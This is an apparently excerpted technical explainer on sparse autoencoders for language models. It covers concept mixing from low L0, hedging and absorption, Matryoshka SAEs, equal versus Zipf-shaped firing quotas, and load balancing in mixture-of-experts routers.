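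A clean latent should have a product near zero on most tokens because its concept is absent. A mixed latent also picks up the other concepts it contains, so a high product indicates mixing. In the 50-concept model, the product was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

The researchers then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The measure rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that detect known concepts from a few latents also worked best near this L0, across more than 100 tasks. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the estimated best L0 was 200 to 250, while many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

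The best L0 probably differs between concepts. *A is for Absorption* tested how well single latents in Gemma Scope detect the first letter of a word. The latents did best at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma 2 2B's layers and 50 to 100 in the second half, below 200 in both cases. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found signs that, at an L0 of 750, some latents had become cleaner and others more mixed.

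If the optimal L0 is unknown, it seems safer to start too high and lower it during training than to start too low and raise it. In the 50-concept model, an SAE whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 during training still learned the correct concepts, while one whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 kept many mixed latents.

### Too few latents in the dictionary

Mixing also occurs when the dictionary is too small to give every concept a latent. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, call this hedging. Suppose an SAE has a latent for concept A but none for concept B, and the two directions have length 1 and are at right angles. If the latent takes the value 1 whenever A is present, the squared error is lowest when it also writes B with strength

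$$c = P(B\mid A)-P(B\mid \text{not }A)$$

On every token, the shared bias supplies the probability of B given that A is absent. When A is present, the latent for A adds the difference between the probability of B with A and without it. The latent therefore represents A alone only if A and B are independent.

In one experiment, B occurred on 20% of the inputs with A and never without it, so the formula gives $c=0.2$. Including B in the latent with this strength lowers the average error on inputs with A from 0.20 to 0.16. The trained latent contained about a quarter as much of B as of A, slightly more than the formula gives, probably because the encoder also responded to B, which raised the activation when B was present. When A and B were independent, the latent contained only A, and the bias contained B with strength 0.2, equal to B's frequency.

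Much the same reasoning applies when L0 is too low, except that B then has its own latent, which is often left out of the active set.

To detect hedging in SAEs trained on language models, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it alongside an unextended copy. If the old latents contain parts of concepts that now have their own latents, they should lose those parts. The researchers therefore measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones and subtracted the movement along 64 random directions. The shift was much larger in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer than in wider ones, but it was still above zero at 65,536, the largest size tested.

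In one case, a single added latent came to fire on links to CSS files in web pages. The existing latent that changed most along the new latent's direction fires on "rel", an HTML attribute used in such links.

L0 had only a minor effect on this measure. This is consistent with the experiments on low L0, because the measure detects only the mixing that additional latents remove.

### Absorption by a more specific latent

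Absorption can occur even when every concept has its own latent. It requires a hierarchy in which a specific concept, such as the word "snake", never occurs without a general one, such as starting with S.

In an invented example, 600 of 10,000 tokens start with S, and 10 of those 600 are "snake". The directions for "starts with S" and "snake" are orthogonal unit vectors, $s$ and $n$. If we ignore all other concepts, the activation vector is $s+n$ on "snake" and $s$ on the other tokens that start with S.

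| | Clean | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| S latent: encoder, decoder | $s$, $s$ | $s-n$, $s$ |
| Snake latent: encoder, decoder | $n$, $n$ | $n$, $s+n$ |
| Active on the 590 other S words | S latent | S latent |
| Active on the 10 cases of "snake" | Both | Snake latent only |
| Total firings | 610 | 600 |

With absorption, the S latent stays off on "snake" because its value is $(s-n)\cdot(s+n)=0$, and the snake latent outputs $s+n$ by itself. Both solutions reconstruct every token perfectly, but absorption reduces the two latents' contribution to L0 from 0.061 to 0.060. The saving grows with the number of specific latents. If latents for 50 different words cover half of the 600 tokens, the latents fire 900 times in the clean solution and 600 times with absorption.

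Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues prove that a penalty on the sum of activations also rewards partial absorption. Let the S latent have encoder direction $s-\delta n$ and the snake latent have decoder direction $n+\delta s$, with $\delta$ between 0 and 1. The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$, but the activations on "snake" add up to $2-\delta$, so each small step towards absorption lowers the loss. If decoder directions must have length 1, the sum falls only from 2 to about 1.41, but it still falls at every step. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but absorption frees a place among the K active latents for another latent, which can then reduce the reconstruction error.

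The "short" example shows this in a real SAE. Latent 6510 fires on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short", where latent 1085 fires instead. Latent 1085's direction is about a fifth as well aligned with "starts with S" as latent 6510's, but its activation is about five times as large, so it contributes a similar amount.

The researchers asked Gemma for the first letter of "short" and removed one latent at a time. Removing latent 1085 had by far the largest effect on the answer. After they took the "starts with S" component out of that latent's direction, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect. This is strong evidence that the latent carries both concepts. Anyone using latent 6510 to detect words that start with S would miss "short", although the latent looks reliable on most other words.

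"A is for Absorption" found absorption in every SAE it tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Its measure counts only cases in which the general latent does not fire at all and one other latent clearly dominates, so it probably underestimates absorption.

*HiPACE* (2026) uses "absorption" for a different outcome, in which a direction for a whole family, such as fruit, replaces separate latents for apple, banana and pear. Suppose $k$ members of the family are present, each differs from the shared direction by a length of $\alpha$, and each active latent costs $\lambda$. Separate latents cost $\lambda k$, while one shared latent costs $\lambda$ plus an error of $\alpha^2k$. Sharing is therefore cheaper when

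$$\lambda>\frac{\alpha^2k}{k-1}$$

This agrees with the threshold in the paper. A strong sparsity penalty can therefore crowd several specific concepts into one latent and leave gaps in a general one.

### What firing frequencies can hide

Any of these faults can occur without producing unusual firing frequencies. In the five-concept model, a correct latent fires on 40% of inputs. At an L0 of 1.8, the latents fire on 36% of inputs on average, even though four of the five are mixed.

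Hedging may not change how often a latent fires. If B occurs only together with A, a latent that mixes in some of B still fires exactly when A is present. A negative component of B doesn't cause extra firings either. The mixed latent fires more often only if B is positively correlated with A but can also occur alone. In *Feature Hedging*, a strong sparsity penalty prevented the mixing in this last case, provided the correlation was weak enough, but did not help in the other two cases.

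Absorption can even make the frequencies more equal. In the example with 50 words, the S latent fires on 3% of tokens instead of 6%, while the specific latents fire as often as before. A histogram of these frequencies would show that one latent fires less often, but not that it fails to fire on tokens where it should.

Latents for combinations of concepts have a similar effect. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a "red triangle" latent that replaces separate latents for "red" and "triangle". Suppose every token describes one of ten shapes in one of ten colours, all equally common.

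| | Separate concepts | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | 20 | 100 |
| Firing frequency of each | 10% | 1% |
| L0 | 2 | 1 |
| Frequency penalty of Smith and colleagues, with $p_0=10\%$ | 4 | 1.1 |

An ordinary L0 penalty favours the combinations, and the frequency penalty favours them more strongly. The resulting dictionary has no dense latents, but every latent carries two concepts, so none represents "red" alone.

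### Matryoshka SAEs

To reduce these effects, Bussmann and colleagues developed Matryoshka SAEs, whose smaller parts must reconstruct the input by themselves. Suppose the S latent belongs to the smallest part and the snake latent does not. The smallest part's squared error on "snake" is then 1 if the S latent fires and 2 if it stays off, so the loss on that part discourages the S latent from staying off.

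They trained Matryoshka SAEs with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and compared them with ordinary BatchTopK SAEs. At an L0 of 40, the results were as follows.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Removing the latents for one concept also disturbed other concepts less. Training took about 50% longer, but at higher L0 the reconstructions preserved the language model's predictions about as well as BatchTopK's did. Automatic explanations scored about the same for both types despite the tenfold difference in absorption, so those scores seem to be a poor test for gaps in general latents.

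Matryoshka SAEs also have more dead latents at low L0, and their smallest parts are narrow dictionaries, where hedging is severe. *Feature Hedging* points out that hedging adds some of "snake" to what the S latent reads, while absorption subtracts it. Changing the weight of the smaller parts in the loss can therefore balance the two effects. In a toy model with one general and three specific concepts, a weight of 0.25 nearly cancelled both.

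For Gemma 2 2B, the researchers used five nested parts and gave each about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one, so the smallest had a weight of about 0.32. This worked better than equal weights or an ordinary SAE on several tests, including detecting known concepts with a few latents. Higher weights worked better on one test of removing unwanted concepts, and the researchers did not understand why. A single set of weights cannot balance every latent, because the correlations differ between concepts.

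On the artificial data of *SynthSAEBench*, Matryoshka SAEs reached an average F1 score of about 0.88 as detectors of true concepts, compared with 0.97 for linear classifiers trained with labels on the most common concepts. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the nesting also doesn't guarantee that different training runs find the same latents. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) instead learn explicit pairs of general and specific latents. They require a link between the two latents' reconstructions as well as their firings, and report that their method finds such pairs much better than existing SAEs do.

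### Wider dictionaries and revived latents

In experiments, enlarging the dictionary reduces hedging but increases absorption. It doesn't solve the problem of too low an L0, because the toy SAEs in *Sparse but Wrong* had one latent for every concept and still mixed concepts together.

Latents in wider dictionaries also fire less reliably. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tested whether latents fire on texts similar to those that normally activate them. In Gemma Scope, the average sensitivity score was 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 latents and 0.85–0.87 with a million.

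*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) found that sensitivity fell more for rare latents than for common ones as TopK SAEs for GPT-2 grew from 3,072 to 12,288 latents. It fell from 0.65 to 0.59 for rare latents and from 0.998 to 0.956 for common ones. The number of active latents also grew, so width may not be the only cause. Either absorption or insufficient training of rare latents would produce such a decline.

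These experiments mostly concern SAEs whose latents already roughly match concepts. In a harder case, Plascencia (2026), *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained ReLU SAEs on 256 artificial concepts in 64 dimensions. None of 3,500 training runs recovered all the concepts, although reconstruction was almost perfect in the 200 main runs. No latent met a strict definition of a merger of two concepts, and most concepts had no latent close to their direction.

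In one comparison, doubling the dictionary from 256 to 512 latents raised the share of concepts with a closely matching latent from 0.1% to 3.6%. With 256 latents, the average latent fired on 30% of inputs, although no concept was present on more than about 3%, so in this case the firing frequencies did reveal a problem. The setting is severe, with four concepts per dimension and no method for reviving dead latents, so the result may not apply to SAEs for language models.

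The idea that reviving dead latents relieves crowding is largely untested. The closest test is the set of experiments that added 64 latents, where the old latents lost parts of the concepts that the new ones took over. A revived latent could have the same effect, but it might instead absorb part of a general concept. In a TopK SAE, it also competes for the same $k$ places, so revival cannot remove the mixing caused by too small a $k$.

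The gains from mean-centring and from the improved Matryoshka auxiliary loss don't settle the question, because both methods also left more latents alive. Researchers could test the assumption by training two copies of the same SAE, reviving dead latents in only one, and comparing the latents that stayed alive in both. If revival relieves crowding, those latents should lose components along the revived latents' directions, as the old latents did in the hedging experiments.

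## Equal use when concepts are unequally common

Crowding also matters when choosing a balancing rule, because equal use should make more units carry several concepts at once when some concepts are more common than others. A unit that is active exactly when its concept is present is active as often as the concept occurs, so equal use requires equally common concepts. Otherwise, several units have to divide a common concept between them, and several rare concepts have to share a unit.

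### Splitting and merging

Suppose 800 tokens each contain one of four concepts, and each token activates one of four units. If the units are used equally, each gets 200 tokens.

| Concept | Tokens | One unit per concept | Equal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | Unit 1 | Units 1 and 2 |
| B | 200 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
| C | 100 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
| D | 100 | Unit 4 | Unit 4 |

Equal use gives the most common concept a second unit and leaves the two rarest with one between them.

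If the units are latents and the concepts have directions of length 1 at right angles to each other, one latent per concept reconstructs every token perfectly. A latent for both C and D can add only one direction to the reconstruction. Ignoring the shared bias, this leaves an average squared error of at least 0.5 on their 200 tokens, or 0.125 over all 800. An expert can treat C and D differently, so sharing one would do less harm.

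Ayonrinde's reason for equal use is that, if all latents are about equally informative, a firing provides the most information about the token when all latents fire equally often. In the example, the identity of the active unit carries 2 bits with equal use and 1.75 bits with one unit per concept. But only 1.5 of the 2 bits are about the concept, and the other 0.5 bits only distinguish unit 1 from unit 2 on tokens that contain A.

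In a real dictionary with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 64, equal use means that each latent fires on 0.39% of tokens. A punctuation mark that makes up 5% of tokens would need 13 latents. About 390 concepts that each occur on one token in 100,000 would have to share a latent.

### Finer concepts and combinations of units

One reply is that A need not count as a single concept. If A is the comma, unit 1 could represent commas in lists and unit 2 could represent commas between clauses. If C and D are apples and pears, unit 4 could represent fruit. Every unit would then have a clear meaning.

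This works only if the meaningful categories happen to fit the quota. If 250 of the 400 commas are in lists and 150 are between clauses, one unit gets 200 list commas and the other gets the remaining 50 plus the 150 between clauses. If C and D are Korean text and chemical formulas, no natural category covers just those two. Even when the categories do fit, no single unit represents commas in general.

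Another reply is that several units can be active at once. Suppose each token in the example activates two units, so equal use means 400 tokens per unit. The following allocation gives each unit 400 tokens.

| Concept | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (400 tokens) | 400 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| B (200 tokens) | 0 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| C (100 tokens) | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| D (100 tokens) | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
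| Total | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 |

The active pair always identifies the concept. Unit 1 is monosemantic because it is active only on concept A. When it is inactive, each of the three possible pairs belongs to a different one of the other concepts. But units 2, 3 and 4 are each active on three concepts, so looking at one of them alone gives little information about the concept. Under equal use, combinations of units can therefore preserve the information without making every unit interpretable.

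A dictionary could also avoid the problem by representing only concepts whose frequency is close to the quota. There may be enough such concepts, since language models probably have more concepts than any dictionary has latents. But omitting the most common concepts would leave a large reconstruction error, so training would favour splitting them across several latents instead.

### How unequal the frequencies are

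In English, the frequency of a word is roughly proportional to one divided by its rank in the frequency list, a pattern known as Zipf's law. Ayonrinde fitted a version of this law to the firing frequencies of latents in SAEs that Gao and colleagues had published:

$$p_r \propto \frac{1}{(r+c)^{a}}$$

Here $p_r$ is the firing frequency of the latent with rank $r$. The fit had an $R^2$ of 0.982 (1 is perfect), and 0.996 for ranks 100 to 20,000. For GPT-2 small, $a$ was about 1 and $c$ about 6.8, compared with typical values of 1 and 2.7 for English words. On this curve, the latent ranked 10th fires about 60 times as often as the one ranked 1,000th.

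Other SAEs also have very unequal firing frequencies, though the exponent varies. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports exponents between 1.00 and 1.20, with a somewhat poorer fit. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath measured 0.74 and 0.57 for two Gemma Scope SAEs in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025). With these exponents, a feature 100 times further down the ranking fires between 14 and 250 times less often. A high $R^2$ is weak evidence for an exact power law, because sorting guarantees a falling curve, but the argument against equal use depends only on large differences in frequency.

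It's less certain that concepts vary as much in frequency as latents do. Michaud and colleagues point out that the relationship between the two can be distorted by absorption, by latents for combinations of concepts, and by one concept being split over many latents. Ayonrinde also speculates that feedback between use and training contributes to the inequality among latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use Zipf-distributed concepts by default in their benchmark, but they cite Ayonrinde among their reasons, so this is not independent support. Text itself provides better evidence, because words, punctuation marks and languages differ enormously in frequency and a model of text has to represent them.

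### Splitting without a quota

SAEs may divide common concepts even when nothing forces them to. Michaud and colleagues treat training as the problem of allocating $N$ latents to concepts. If concept $i$ occurs with frequency $p_i$ and contributes a loss $L_i(n_i)$ when $n_i$ latents represent it, the best allocation minimizes

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \qquad\text{with}\qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

For a concept that is simply present or absent, one latent is enough. The best dictionary then has one latent for each of the $N$ most common concepts and none for the rest. But some concepts have a continuous range of values, like points on a circle. Additional latents can each cover a smaller arc and lower the loss further. If the loss falls as $n^{-\beta}$ for every concept, the best allocation is

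$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)}$$

If a concept's latents divide its tokens equally without overlap, each latent fires with a frequency proportional to $p_i^{\beta/(1+\beta)}$. The table compares two concepts, one 1,000 times as common as the other.

| $\beta$ | Latents for the common concept, per latent for the rare one | How much more often each of them fires |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1,000 | Equally often |
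| 0.05 | 720 | 1.4 times |
| 1 | 32 | 32 times |
| Very large | 1 | 1,000 times |

In this model, equal use is the best allocation only when $\beta$ is close to zero, meaning the loss keeps falling, but very slowly, as a concept gets more latents. A small $\beta$ can leave many rare concepts without a latent. Michaud and colleagues simulated a dictionary of 100 million latents in which only the most common concept had a continuous range and a small $\beta$, and the dictionary found only 3 million concepts.

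It is unclear whether this happens in real SAEs. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points from hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, $\beta$ was about 0.05. On higher-dimensional spheres, the SAEs could use at least 10,000 latents before the loss levelled off. When the distance from the centre also varied, which the researchers consider more realistic, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension.

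If an SAE splits a concept very finely, many latents should have nearly the same direction. Michaud and colleagues found few such latents in the Gemma Scope SAEs, at most 10 to 100 in some of them. In the SAE they examined more closely, each such latent's nearest neighbour was dead over more than 250 million tokens. This suggests that these SAEs do not split concepts on a large scale, at least in this way, and that an equal quota would force splitting that ordinary training does not produce.

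### Equal and unequal quotas

The idea of giving each unit a quota predates its use on language models. In *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2014), each unit keeps only its highest activations in a batch, for example the top 5%, so every unit learns from every batch. On images of handwritten digits, units with a large quota learned small local fragments. Units with a smaller quota learned longer pen strokes, which were better for recognizing digits, and units with a very small quota learned patterns too global to separate a digit into parts.

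Ayonrinde's Feature Choice SAEs apply this idea to latents by fixing the number of tokens on which each one fires. Ayonrinde also proposes Mutual Choice SAEs, which keep the highest activations in the whole batch without fixing the number of tokens per latent or the number of active latents per token. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) independently proposes nearly the same method, which reconstructed Gemma 2 2B's activations better than TopK did.

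Mutual Choice and Feature Choice can both use more latents on difficult tokens and fewer on easy ones. The start-of-text marker, which always has the same activation vector, needed about 10 latents, far fewer than most tokens.

However, Mutual Choice and BatchTopK have to compare the activations of different latents. In *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs*, Oozeer and Prakash (2025) warn of an "activation lottery" in which rare latents with large activations displace more informative ones with smaller activations. Their remedy first selects a pool of latents that score highly over the whole batch, which favours widely used latents and so works against balance. No pool size was best on every measure. Feature Choice avoids the problem by comparing each latent's activation on a token only with that latent's activations on other tokens.

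Feature Choice still needs a quota for each latent. An equal quota divides the total number of firings by the number of latents. The alternative follows the Zipf curve, so that the latent with rank $r$ may fire on

$$m_r=\min\!\left(\left\lfloor\frac{Z}{(r+c)^a}\right\rfloor,\;m_{\max}\right)$$

tokens in a batch. $Z$ makes the quotas add up to the total number of firings, before rounding down and applying the maximum $m_{\max}$. Ayonrinde's experiments used batches of 1,536 tokens and activated 0.8% of the latents per token. For the largest dictionary, with 24,576 latents, this gives the following quotas, assuming the maximum doesn't apply at these ranks.

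| Rank of latent | Equal quota | Zipf quota |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 348 |
| 1,000 | 12 | 36 |
| 10,000 | 12 | 3 |
| 24,576 | 12 | 1 |

Ayonrinde trained Mutual Choice SAEs on layer 6 of GPT-2 small and then fine-tuned them with quotas. Zipf quotas beat equal quotas by more than 10% on loss recovered, the share of the language model's performance that remains when reconstructions replace its real activation vectors.

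This result agrees with the split-and-merge argument but doesn't show directly that latents split or merged concepts. A simpler cause may also have contributed. Mutual Choice training allows unequal frequencies, so if both versions were fine-tuned from the same kind of SAE, equal quotas forced a larger change. Training both from scratch would remove this difference, and comparing the latents with known concepts would show how equal quotas affect the latents.

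*The Hidden Uniform Cluster Prior in Self-Supervised Learning* (Assran, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect on concepts more directly, in image models trained without labels. Many methods for training such models include a term that prevents the model from giving every image the same output. The paper showed that these terms also favour grouping the images into clusters of about equal size.

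They then trained models on ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes are about equally common, using batches with images from either 960 classes or only 2 or 8. Each image was equally likely to appear overall. When a batch has so few classes, clusters of equal size have to cut across the classes or split them. Accuracy in recognizing the ImageNet classes was 11 to 18 percentage points lower with these batches for the three methods with a term favoring clusters of equal size, and less than one point lower for two methods without it. Accuracy in judging distances in images hardly changed, so the models seem to have lost information mainly about what the images showed.

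Assran and colleagues also replaced the preference for equally sized clusters with a preference for sizes that follow a power law. This improved the representations that models learned from iNaturalist 2018, a dataset whose classes differ greatly in frequency. These models are not SAEs, but the result shows that a preference for equal use can change which concepts a network learns, and that a target closer to the data's distribution can reduce the harm.

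### Latents that fire less than the curve predicts

Ayonrinde also uses the Zipf curve to find dying latents. A latent counts as dying if it is among the 25% that fire least and fires less than 60% as often as the curve predicts for its rank. In the dictionary of 24,576 latents, the curve predicts that the latent ranked 20,000th fires on about 0.12% of tokens, so it would count as dying below about 0.07%. The aux_zipf loss trains dying latents to reconstruct the remaining error, as AuxK does for dead ones, so it can help latents before they die and continue to help those that have only just recovered.

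The method assumes that latents below the curve are underused. In the published SAEs that Ayonrinde examined, firing frequencies fell well below the curve after about rank 20,000, and *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* reports a similar drop. Training brings more latents up to the curve, which gives some support to Ayonrinde's interpretation. In an untrained dictionary the drop began at about rank 3,000, compared with 24,000 after training.

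But concept frequencies might also fall faster than Zipf's law predicts at the rare end, or the language model might not represent the rarest concepts at all. A latent for a very rare concept could then count as dying even though it fires whenever its concept appears. The extra training might make it respond to unrelated tokens that the rest of the dictionary reconstructs badly.

### Zero dead latents

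Ayonrinde reports that Feature Choice SAEs have no dead latents, even in dictionaries of 16 and 34 million latents. But the experiments described used GPT-2 small and dictionaries with 4 to 32 times as many latents as its vectors have dimensions, which is at most 24,576 latents.

The claim is hard to extend to very large dictionaries. For every latent to fire in every batch, the number of tokens in the batch times L0 must be at least the number of latents. Gao and colleagues used batches of 131,072 tokens. With an L0 of 100, a batch of that size produces 13.1 million firings, too few for 16 million latents. Keeping 0.8% of the latents active, as in the GPT-2 experiments, would mean 272,000 active latents per token in a dictionary of 34 million. Latents could instead take turns over several batches, and Ayonrinde recommends batches large enough for each latent to fire every few batches.

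Feature Choice leaves no latents dead, even in a small dictionary, because it makes every latent fire on its highest-scoring token in each batch, including latents with random weights. This helps training, because each latent receives a gradient and may learn something useful. But the number of dead latents no longer indicates how many have done so. A more informative test would fix the latents' thresholds after training and count how many latents improve the reconstruction of new text when they fire.

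### From a batch to a single token

When a rule compares tokens within a batch, whether a latent fires on one token depends on the other tokens in the batch. BatchTopK avoids this problem after training by using a fixed threshold, which is the average over many batches of the smallest activation that the rule kept. A latent then fires whenever its activation exceeds the threshold. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the same solution.

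Ayonrinde also recommends a threshold for single tokens. For Feature Choice, each latent needs its own threshold, because latents differ in how strongly they activate and a common threshold would not reproduce the quotas. If a latent's quota is 36 tokens in 1,536, its threshold should be the value that its activation exceeds on 2.3% of tokens in a large sample. Makhzani and Frey removed the limit after training, so their units could be active more often than during training.

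A threshold also lets a latent stay off when its concept is absent, but it can't undo what the latent learned under the quota. Suppose a concept occurs 1.5 times per batch on average and its latent has a quota of one token. If the occurrences are independent, 22% of batches don't contain the concept, and the latent has to fire on some other token. Another 44% contain it at least twice, and the latent misses at least one occurrence. So even a quota close to the concept's average frequency is wrong in most batches. In a batch 100 times larger, the concept would occur 150 times on average, with a standard deviation of only 12.

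### Group Bias Adaptation

A less strict approach limits how often a latent can fire without requiring an exact number. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) does this with Group Bias Adaptation, which divides the latents into groups with different target frequencies so that some can represent common concepts and others rare ones.

The method controls firing through each latent's bias, which ordinary training no longer changes. Every 50 steps, it compares the recent firing frequency $\hat p_i$ of each latent with the target $p_k$ of its group:

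$$b_i \leftarrow \begin{cases}\max(b_i-\gamma_-\,r_i,\,-1) & \text{if } \hat p_i>p_k\\[2pt] \min(b_i+\gamma_+\,\bar r_k,\,0) & \text{if } \hat p_i<10^{-6}\\[2pt] b_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $r_i$ is the latent's highest recent pre-activation, or zero if that is negative, and $\bar r_k$ is the average of $r_i$ over the latents in the group that have fired. The constants $\gamma_-$ and $\gamma_+$ make the changes gradual. The method raises a bias only when a latent has almost stopped firing, so the target acts as an upper limit. But a latent for a very common concept can keep exceeding its target, because the bias cannot fall below $-1$.

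The default setup has ten groups of equal size, with target firing rates from 10% down to 0.1%. In a dictionary of 66,000 latents, the 6,600 with a 10% target would add an average of 660 active latents per token if they all reached that rate. But a TopK SAE with 300 active latents reconstructed about as well, and the two methods performed similarly at equal sparsity. Most latents in the 10% group therefore probably fire much less often than their target allows.

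Chen and colleagues prove that a simplified version with a single group recovers every concept. The proof makes several assumptions:

- Each activation vector combines a small number of concepts, and the concepts have random directions.
- Any two concepts rarely occur together.
- All concepts are about equally common, up to a factor that grows slowly with their number.
- The bias is fixed, and the latents' outputs are so small that they don't affect one another's training.
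- The dictionary is very large.

With high probability, every concept then has at least one latent whose direction is arbitrarily close to the concept's direction. For three equally strong concepts per token and a firing frequency of 1%, the proof requires roughly a million latents per concept. In simulations where the latents did affect one another, three or fewer latents per concept were enough. Once a latent has learned a concept, it removes that concept from the remaining error, which makes other latents less likely to learn it.

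The theorem assumes nearly equal frequencies, and equal use does little harm in that case. The theorem is more useful for judging how accurate a target needs to be. If a concept occurs with frequency $f$, the target should be above $f$ but below a limit, which is about $f^{2/3}$ for three equally strong concepts per token and sufficiently long vectors. For a concept on one token in 10,000, the target could be anywhere between about 0.01% and 0.2%.

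Chen and colleagues ran a simulation in which half of the concepts were rarer than the rest. With a single target, recovery of the rare concepts fell sharply once they were less than 0.3 times as common as the others. With several groups, each with its own target, the SAE still recovered a good share of them when they were less than 0.1 times as common. When half of the concepts were weaker instead of rarer, grouping gave no clear advantage. This supports the idea that different targets help because they accommodate different frequencies.

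The researchers also trained SAEs on the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, using text from GitHub and Wikipedia. At equal sparsity, SAEs with several groups had a lower reconstruction error than those with a single target in every comparison. With at least ten groups and a highest target of at least 10%, the number of groups made little difference. The error increased when the highest target was 5%, as expected if the limit interfered with common concepts.

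Interpretability received less attention. Chen and colleagues measured how many latents reappeared in separate training runs, and more did with Group Bias Adaptation than with TopK. In three of four comparisons, even more reappeared when the SAE was instead trained with a penalty on the sum of its activations. These comparisons covered only the latents with the strongest or most distinctive activations, either the top 0.3% (about 200 of 66,000) or the top 0.05% (about 33).

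### Equal use only at the start

In January 2025, Anthropic described a method that makes latents equally active only at the beginning of training. The method sets each latent's initial bias so that, in a dictionary of $m$ latents, each one fires on $10{,}000/m$ of the tokens in a data sample. About 10,000 latents then fire on each token. In a dictionary of a million latents, each starts out firing on 1% of tokens.

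This should also prevent the early deaths that a large average activation causes. If the average pushes a latent's pre-activation far below zero, the method gives that latent a higher bias to compensate. The sparsity penalty then rises from zero to its full value over all of training. As the total number of firings falls, the latents no longer have to be equally active, so each can settle at a firing rate that matches how often its concept occurs.

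Anthropic also applied a small penalty to latents that do not fire and found it very helpful against dead latents. The team considered the initial biases important for this too, but had not tested every part of the setup extensively, so it is unknown how much equal starting frequencies help on their own.

### What a quota has to match

An exact quota for a latent leaves its concept intact only if the quota matches the concept's frequency. Nobody knows that frequency before training, and it depends on the text. For instance, curly brackets are far more common on GitHub than on Wikipedia, so a latent for them needs a higher quota on GitHub.

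A Zipf curve provides a realistic spread of quotas but doesn't determine which latent should get which quota. Ayonrinde assigns them by firing rank. If a latent for a common concept fires too rarely during training, its low rank gives it a small quota, which prevents it from firing as often as it should. A better procedure would let latents move between quotas when this improves the reconstruction.

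Setting an upper limit takes much less information than setting an exact quota, because the limit only has to exceed the concept's frequency. The theorem of Chen and colleagues suggests that a limit ten times too high can still work. Equal starting frequencies require no information about concepts, because training can change the frequencies later. A generous upper limit or an equal start is therefore safer than an exact quota if the aim is to keep latents trainable without determining what they represent. An equal quota is safe only when the concepts are about equally common.

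## Routing collapse and the rules that balance experts

Without a balancing rule, the router in a mixture-of-experts model tends to send most tokens to a few experts, a state known as routing collapse. Developers therefore add rules that push the experts towards equal use, even though concepts are not equally common.

### Collapsed routers and dead experts

Shazeer and colleagues measured how uneven the loads become without balancing in a language model with 256 experts, of which 4 process each token. The busiest expert received about 28% of the tokens, 17.8 times the 1.6% it would receive under equal use. The loads varied as much as if about 25 experts had split the work equally and the other 231 had done nothing. The unbalanced model's perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, was 39.8, compared with about 35.6 for the balanced models (lower is better).

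*OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) compares training a model with and without a load-balancing loss. Without it, the router in the first layer initially sent every token to the same expert, and later began to send some to a second one. The other experts were "dead weights" that took up memory. After only a few billion tokens, the unbalanced model had a higher loss on both training and validation text.

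The effect can be much smaller with few experts. *Self-Routing* (Mohamud, Wagner and Ravanelli, 2026) compared three versions of a small language model with 8 experts per layer, 2 of them active.

| Balancing rule | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.842 |
| Load-balancing loss | 2.821 |
| Expert choice | 2.818 |

The load-balancing loss lowered perplexity by about 2%, compared with 11% in the experiment of Shazeer and colleagues. When Mohamud and colleagues repeated shorter runs of two related routers, the validation loss had a standard deviation of about 0.003, so the 0.021 improvement in loss is probably real. The gain may be smaller than Shazeer's because a fully collapsed router with 2 of 8 experts active still uses a quarter of them, while one with 4 of 256 active uses only a sixty-fourth.

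A dead expert is one that receives almost no tokens over a stated stretch of text. Its weights get no gradient, like those of a dead latent. A latent can die because its pre-activation never rises above zero, but a router always selects $k$ experts, however low their scores, so an expert can die only if other experts score higher. A dead expert is also easier to revive than a dead latent, because raising its score is enough to send it tokens to train on. Its death reduces the capacity of the language model itself, which a dead latent leaves unchanged.

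Measuring load alone can fail to reveal a useless expert. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (Hernanz, 2026) describes a model of about 60 billion parameters that Jin and colleagues trained with a balancing rule. The experts in its lowest mixture-of-experts layers received little gradient, and weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights, reduced theirs until removing those experts barely changed the model.

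### Training every expert and loading every device

Balancing gives every expert enough tokens to learn from and every device about the same amount of work. Experts don't need equal shares of tokens to learn, and it makes little difference which batch their tokens come from. Devices do need equal work at every step, but experts on the same device can receive different numbers of tokens.

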